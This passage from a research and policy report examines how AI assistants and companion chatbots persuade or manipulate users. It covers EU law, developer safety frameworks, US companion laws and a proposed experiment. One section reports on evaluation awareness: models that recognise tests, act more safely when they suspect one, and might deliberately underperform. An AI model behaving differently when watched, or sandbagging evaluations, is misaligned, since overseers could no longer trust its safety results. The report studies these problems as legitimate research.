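Harm may be even harder to prove. Under a preamble to the Act, harm can accumulate over time and can be psychological or financial. Milo's user spends €720 a year on products that work as described, which is a minor expense for some people and a serious one for others. Her dependence might count as psychological harm, but Kirk and colleagues found no clear harm to the average participant after a month with a warm chatbot. A regulator would need longer-term evidence about the most attached users.

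A separate ban, also in Article 5, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. The case against Milo would be considerably stronger if the user were 14 or deep in debt. Loneliness isn't listed, and it is unclear whether a court would treat it as a "social situation", although it may be the most important vulnerability for AI companions.

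The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, so courts may settle these questions differently. According to the same report, the guidelines rule out using AI to trick people into spending money, but Milo doesn't trick anyone.

Older consumer law may be a greater legal risk to Milo's maker. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans unfair practices that distort the average consumer's buying decisions, even if they cause no significant harm. If Milo hid the commission, a regulator could probably act on that alone, and a saved conversation would be enough to prove it.

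### The code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet that requirement, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed its safety chapter. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

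CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out conversations with several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

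The description fits the research fairly well, since conversations persuaded people more than static messages and users were poor at noticing hidden aims. But the code leaves the measurement to the developer. Each company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code sets no limit, in percentage points, on how persuasive a model may be. Two companies could therefore test the same model, choose different limits and reach opposite conclusions while both following the code.

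It mostly doesn't cover Milo. If his maker rents a model from a large developer, that developer must assess systemic risk, but it may never see how Milo behaves after six months. The developer could test whether its model can play a character like Milo, but nearly any capable model can.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that defines when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version, published in April 2026, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

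An alert threshold is set below the critical level and should warn the company that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely and plans a response, which usually includes more safeguards. If the company concludes the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead change the alert threshold.

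The evidence comes mainly from studies with human participants like those described earlier. Because the critical level concerns misuse, Google DeepMind relies on efficacy, and the number of manipulative cues has little effect on the result. A model that frightened and shamed people more often than its predecessor could stay below the threshold if it changed no more minds.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't give the odds ratio that would have triggered the alert, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's 3.6 came close. An odds ratio is also a poor measure of how many people would change their behaviour. If 35% of people in the control group switch to another product, a ratio of 3.6 means that 66% of those who talk to the model do, a difference of 31 pp. If only 2% of the control group would hand over their savings, the same ratio means that about 7% of those who talk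 to the model would, a difference of 5 pp that could easily do more damage than the first.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model, released in August, had some ability to influence people in one-on-one conversations but stayed below the alert threshold. It also sensibly warns that tests may not bring out a model's full ability and that people could misuse it on a large scale.

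Gemini 3.8 Flash followed in September. The company didn't run a full assessment because it had found no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its framework covers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests for most dangers, but it is riskier for persuasion. To decide whether a new version needs retesting, the company looks at factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may add quick automated tests. But models of the same size can differ in persuasiveness, as the two versions of GPT-4o apparently did, and a developer can make a model much warmer without improving its mathematics or coding.

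Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Gemini adds less risk, because people could use the rival's model anyway. But if every developer reasoned this way, all their models could become more manipulative without any single release adding much risk on its own.

None of this would cover Milo, whose users lose modest sums and some of their time in the evenings. The company also tracks a lower level of capability, at which harm would be significant but not severe, for biological and similar weapons and for AI that might undermine human control, but it has no such level for manipulation. And because the critical level concerns people misusing a model, it isn't designed for an ordinary product that users have come to like too much.

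### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI went in the opposite direction, removing persuasion from its list of potentially catastrophic risks in April 2025, eighteen months after Altman had predicted superhuman persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had treated persuasion as one of four such risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for it.

Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

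There is a good case for this decision. A pathogen can't be recalled once someone has released it, whereas most of AI's effect on opinions in the British experiments faded within months. Persuasion is also a poor fit for a policy about sudden disasters. But whether persuasion meets the severity requirement depends on whether one counts small losses across many people. If a slanted assistant cost each of 1.2 billion users $200, the total would be $240 billion, although few of them would notice a catastrophe. And measurability is hardly a reason to leave persuasion out, since many experiments have now measured it.

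Keeping the category would probably not have prevented the flattering GPT-4o update, which came out nine days after the new framework, because the old tests measured how well a model could argue, not how much it flattered people. A later change is more relevant to Milo. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models when it published its estimate of how many users were emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Such a test can measure whether a model's replies encourage dependence, but not whether people who are already dependent buy what the model recommends.

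Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but none for persuasion. The company's usage policy forbids customers to use Claude for influence operations, a rule that covers deliberate misuse by a customer more easily than a product that charms its users. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the EU code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation, so the differences between the companies' own policies matter less than they did in early 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, as a potentially dangerous capability that the company assesses.

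### Companion laws in California and New York

The two American states require much less, and compliance is far easier to prove. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires an AI companion to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The company must also have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

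California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. A companion chatbot must disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. The company that runs it must publish a suicide and self-harm protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

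An investigator with an account can prove a breach of the notice rules in three hours, without having to estimate what users would otherwise have done. But judging by the experiments on AI labels, the notices would do little to weaken Milo's influence.

The laws also differ in which products they cover. New York's applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, while California's applies to those capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The difference matters for general-purpose assistants, which many people use for companionship. In New York, a company could argue that it never designed its assistant as a companion, even if many users had fallen in love with it.

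California nearly regulated how companion chatbots keep users engaged. An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that keeps people playing slot machines. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since hardly any company could prove that its chatbot is incapable of saying something harmful.

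A narrower rule would be easier to test. If lawmakers banned replies that resist a goodbye, for example, an investigator could check an app by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test. Lawmakers could also ban companions from recommending purchases to minors, or require that any recommendation appear outside the conversation as an ordinary advertisement. Either purchase rule would cover Milo without anyone having to prove that his user was too attached to him to refuse. Each would also stop some recommendations that users want, such as when a teenager asks his companion which book to buy.

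Rules of this kind still couldn't show how much influence a companion gains from a user's attachment. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing. An agency with that power could also ask for the results of experiments in which a company changed a companion's warmth and recorded what users bought.

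## Comparing the cases: what a good measurement would need

The experiments described so far measured influence in different ways, over periods from a few minutes to eight weeks.

| Experiment | What researchers varied | What they measured | Length of contact | Comparison | Main result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | Model, training, instructions | Opinions | 9 minutes | No persuasive chat | Asking for facts raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 pp | Only strangers |
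| Hackenburg and colleagues, experts | Human or AI persuader, AI's speed | Opinions, donations | 14 minutes | Non-political chat | AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 pp | Nobody knew their partner |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Persuasion strategy | Opinions, signatures | 7 minutes | Neutral chat | Signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 pp | Mostly moved people who already agreed |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Hidden goal, manipulative cues | Cues, beliefs, small stakes | Five exchanges or more | One-sided cards | More cues seldom meant more success | No openly honest persuader |
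| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden goal, psychological tactics | Choices between options | Three imaginary situations | Neutral assistant | 61% switched to a harmful financial option, against 28% | Nothing at stake |
| Jones and colleagues | Whether the adviser was right | Answers followed | Five short chats | Adviser that was always right | Without feedback, bad advisers did as well as good ones | Same manner throughout |
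| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth, tailoring | Confidence in experts, a decision | One chat, within a study of about 12 minutes | Neutral assistant | Warmth did not help | No relationship, no right answer |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory | Liking, attachment | 20 chats in a month | Colder versions | Warmth raised sadness at parting by 6.0 pp | Persuasion results unpublished |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Reply to a goodbye | Time and messages | 15 minutes | Neutral farewell | The best tactic held people for 82 extra seconds | No decision except whether to stay |
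| Velez and colleagues | Covert instruction to persuade | Opinions | 8 weeks | Same assistant without the instruction | Views moved by 0.034 SD | Assistant not designed to be liked |

Few researchers have both varied how attached people were and reported the effect on persuasion. Yazan and colleagues varied warmth and measured persuasion, but only in one short session. Kirk and colleagues have yet to publish their persuasion results.

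In another experiment, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with some participants, had others' answers to a long questionnaire, and had no personal information about the rest. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice. But they also came to think it more competent and useful, and either would be a sensible reason to take its advice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't assign closeness at random.

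The study ended with a task that separated good suggestions from bad ones. Participants listed unusual uses for a household object, and the chatbot offered ideas, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, but not detectably more impossible ones. The difference in plausible suggestions was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance. If it is real, memory made people more willing to accept help without making them worse at judging it. A study that counted only accepted suggestions would have recorded this as a rise in influence.

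### A test with good and bad advice

This report proposes a test that nobody has run. Researchers would randomly assign each participant a warm assistant or an equally capable neutral one, to use for ordinary tasks for either a day or three months. The assistant would then advise them on a choice that has a right answer, such as which of two phone contracts is cheaper for someone who makes few calls. A random half of the participants would get good advice, and the rest would get bad advice.

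The researchers would write this advice beforehand, and every version of the assistant would deliver it word for word. Keeping only the arguments the same isn't enough. Yazan and colleagues did that, but their tailored answers were still about 21 words longer than the others. Both warmth and tailoring also made the answers easier to read. When they adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant.

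If "uptake" means the share of people who follow the advice, two subtractions give the results:

charisma effect = uptake from the warm assistant − uptake from the neutral assistant

loss of discernment = charisma effect for bad advice − charisma effect for good advice

The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Advice and length of relationship | Neutral | Warm | Charisma effect |
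|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, after a day | 60% | 64% | 4 pp |
| Bad advice, after a day | 30% | 34% | 4 pp |
| Good advice, after three months | 62% | 72% | 10 pp |
| Bad advice, after three months | 32% | 47% | 15 pp |

After a day, warmth makes people slightly more likely to follow any advice, and the loss of discernment is 4 − 4 = 0. After three months, the loss is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. Familiarity alone has little effect in this example, since uptake from the neutral assistant rises by only 2 percentage points. The rest of the growth comes from three months with a warm assistant.

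Whether a positive charisma effect helps or harms users depends on how good the assistant's advice is. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 900 of them are good. Based on the three-month figures, its warmth leads people to follow 90 more good pieces and 15 more bad ones. If only 500 are good, they follow 50 more good pieces and 75 more bad ones. An assistant's charm could therefore help its users for years and begin to harm them when a new owner changes what it recommends.

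Participants should give an opinion and also make a real choice with part of their payment, because opinions were a poor guide to actions in the petition experiments. They shouldn't learn whether the advice was right until the study ends, since Jones and colleagues found that people stop trusting a bad adviser once they see its mistakes. It would also help to have some participants rate the assistant on a charisma questionnaire, to check that the warm version came across as charming.

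The design has three weaknesses. If 95% of people already follow the neutral assistant's good advice, warmth can hardly raise that figure, and the formula will show a loss of discernment that is only a ceiling effect. Researchers would need to pilot the questions and keep those on which uptake is neither very high nor very low. The warm version must also be no more sycophantic than the neutral one, which is hard to achieve because the steering vector in the month-long trial raised both warmth and sycophancy. Finally, a fixed script excludes any advantage a warm assistant would gain from choosing its own words. Adding a group whose assistants argue freely would show how large that advantage is.

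### How many people it would take

Small effects need large samples. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The effect is measured in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect an effect of 0.034 SD, the size that Velez and colleagues found, a study would need about 13,600 people per group.

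Asking people for their views beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in their final answers was there at the start. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each participant's opinion. With those, a sample of 2,566 people gave a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) of 0.018 SD. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD requires a standard error of 0.034 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.012 SD. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about 5,600 people in total would have been enough, instead of 27,200.

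The proposed test can't use that shortcut, because nobody has a prior opinion about an unfamiliar phone contract. Detecting the invented 5-percentage-point loss of discernment would take about 2,800 people in each of the four three-month groups, or more than 11,000 in total. Giving each person several choices, some with good advice and some with bad, would reduce that number considerably.

No trial of ordinary users could detect rare but severe harm this way. Suppose an assistant moves one user in a thousand by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 0.001 SD, so by the formula a trial would need about 15.7 million people per group. With 1.2 billion users, the assistant would affect 1.2 million people at that rate.

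Testing a narrower group helps if researchers can guess who is at risk. If one in ten of the most attached users were susceptible, the average shift in that group would be 0.1 SD, and about 1,600 people per trial group would be enough. If researchers can't guess who is at risk, the practical method is case-finding, which epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They would look for people who had, for example, given away their savings after long conversations with a chatbot, and compare their chat logs with those of similar users who hadn't. This would at least find such cases, but it is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, because people already in trouble may seek out a warm chatbot. It also needs records that only the companies hold.

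### From one conversation to a population

An effect on one user says little about influence at scale until it is combined with three other quantities:

people moved = reach × share exposed × effect on those exposed × share retained

The covert trial supplies rough values for a company that quietly promotes one side of an issue to 100 million users. About 51% would hear an argument. The trial's average effect on a yes-or-no question was 1 pp, which implies about 2 pp among those who heard one. If 40% of the effect is left after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up with GPT-4o, the result is:

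100,000,000 × 0.51 × 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 400,000 people

The third term must be the effect on people who were exposed. Using the 1 percentage-point average would count exposure twice, because that average already includes everyone who heard nothing. For the same reason, the right figure on the trial's attitude scale is 0.068 SD, not 0.034 SD.

The answer is very uncertain. The trial's margin of error on the yes-or-no question allows anything from no gain to about 1.5 million people. The 40% also comes from a different experiment, in which people had one long conversation about politics. Many arguments in the covert trial were weeks old by the final survey, so some of the fading had already happened and the formula may count it twice.

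The terms also depend on one another. A company could raise the share exposed by having its assistant bring up the issue more often, but annoyed users might leave, which would lower its reach. Velez and colleagues found a hint of this using a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. It scored the covert assistant's replies 0.41 SD higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

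So the formula is more useful for finding which quantity matters most than for forecasting. The share exposed would be tiny for abortion but could be close to one for shopping advice, where the unknown would be the effect.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaved well only when it appeared to be in a test, its safety results would be misleading. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether conversations and task records came from a test or from real use. The score can be read as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

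That result measures how well models recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that they consider whether they are being tested without a prompt to do so, or that they act differently if they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety questions, though not always in the same direction. It cites another in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or deleting them, had at most a small effect on its answers.

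*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that three open models were unsafe less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was unsafe 24% of the time when it mentioned a test and 39% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and models that suspected a test weren't always cautious. In one run, a model reasoned that the scene was probably a test and that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and it went ahead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

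The proposed test is partly protected against a model recognizing it, because researchers write the crucial advice and the model can't soften it. Recognition matters much more when measuring propensity, or how often a model manipulates people of its own accord, because a low count of manipulative cues might only mean that the model recognized it was being tested.

One remedy is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies carry traces of the model that wrote them, and that these traces affect how test-like the conversation seems. Replacing as many as nine messages didn't remove the effect. They recommend using real conversations with the same family of models, but for most commercial models only the developer has many such conversations.

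Short replays can also mislead by understating how much an assistant's instructions affect which subjects come up. Before the covert trial, Velez and colleagues tested their instructions on 100 opening messages from real users. The assistant brought up universal basic income in 30% of conversations when told to support the idea and 23% when told to oppose it. The gap was wider in the first week of the trial, when 29% of participants using the supporting assistant and 16% of those using the opposing one encountered the subject.

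### Refusals that look like weakness

If a model refuses to persuade anyone, its measured effect will be zero, but this doesn't show what it could do without its safeguards. Partial refusal is harder to spot. If a model moves people by 10 percentage points when it argues its case but declines in 60% of conversations, its average effect is 4 points, which makes it look like a mediocre persuader.

Something like this may have happened in the health task of Google DeepMind's manipulation test. Even a cooperative model sometimes fails to argue its assigned side. In simulated exchanges before the covert trial, DeepSeek V3.2 argued its side in 45 of 60 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 53 of 60.

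A good report would give the refusal rate next to the effect. A model may refuse on exactly the subjects where people are hardest or easiest to persuade, so leaving out refusals could skew the average. Developers can do better by testing both the public version, which ordinary users face, and a version with the relevant safeguards removed, which shows what someone could achieve by getting round them. Even then, a model might deliberately underperform, as testers of other dangerous abilities already worry.

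### Simulated participants

Given these numbers, replacing the people with language models would be convenient. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tried this with an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without feedback from an AI. The simulated participants could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not necessarily the two things a test of charisma most needs to measure, which are how large the effect was and how much it differed between groups.

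*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated participants changed their beliefs about as much as their human counterparts only when researchers gave them realistic starting opinions. The match got worse as those opinions moved further from the human ones. Describing someone's age and personality wasn't a good substitute for providing realistic starting opinions.

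Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, favour using simulations alongside people and correcting for the difference. In a simple version, researchers might run an experiment on 500 people and on simulated copies of them. If the effect is 10 percentage points in the simulation and 6 in the people, the simulation overstates it by about 4 points. Researchers can then subtract 4 points from the result of a much larger simulated sample. The correction holds only if the simulation's error is the same in the larger sample as in the original 500.

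That assumption looks doubtful for attachment. A prompt can describe a simulated user as having confided in a companion every night for two years, but researchers would need data on real people in that position to check the result, and such data hardly exist. For now, simulated participants could help researchers choose phone contracts and spot confusing advice before the real test, but they can't supply its main result.

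### What researchers may do to people

The proposed test would encourage people to bond with a machine and then have it mislead some of them. Keeping the stakes small deals with part of this ethical problem, and researchers can repay anyone who loses money through bad advice. In *Tailored to you*, for example, Akbulut and colleagues told participants that part of their bonus depended on the final task, then paid everyone the full amount, explained the purpose of the study and offered to delete their data.

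The effects of months of warmth are harder to undo. When the same researchers ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, they noticed the chatbot heightening the emotional content of some conversations and rewrote its instructions. A three-month study would need someone to watch for that throughout, and a gradual ending for anyone who had grown attached. It should probably also track participants' other relationships. After five days, people in two of the three groups in *Tailored to you* were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which could leave them with fewer people to catch an assistant's mistakes.

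Informed consent can also weaken the effect under study. Velez and colleagues rightly told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but nobody warns the targets of a real covert campaign. The people an ethics committee would most want to exclude, such as those in a mental health crisis, may also be the most easily harmed. A gentler study would start with people who already use a warm AI companion and offer a randomly chosen half of them a less warm version. This would reduce influence rather than add it, though some users would mind a great deal.

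### Who can see the conversations

Velez and colleagues had to build their own assistant because outsiders can't change ChatGPT's instructions for a random half of its users. OpenAI, or any other company with a popular assistant, could run that experiment itself. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish about how people use these products.

The estimated share of conversations that give an assistant an opening for political persuasion depends heavily on which conversations count as political. In the Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. The broader definition implies about eleven times as many openings, and nobody outside the company can read the conversations to decide which definition is right.

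Independent researchers could define what to count, have the company apply those definitions to its logs, and receive only the counts, not the conversations. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read a random sample to check that the conversations were classified correctly. To find individual cases, researchers could ask users for consent to link their chats to a survey or to their bank records, because a chat log shows that an assistant recommended a pension fund, but usually not whether the user bought it.
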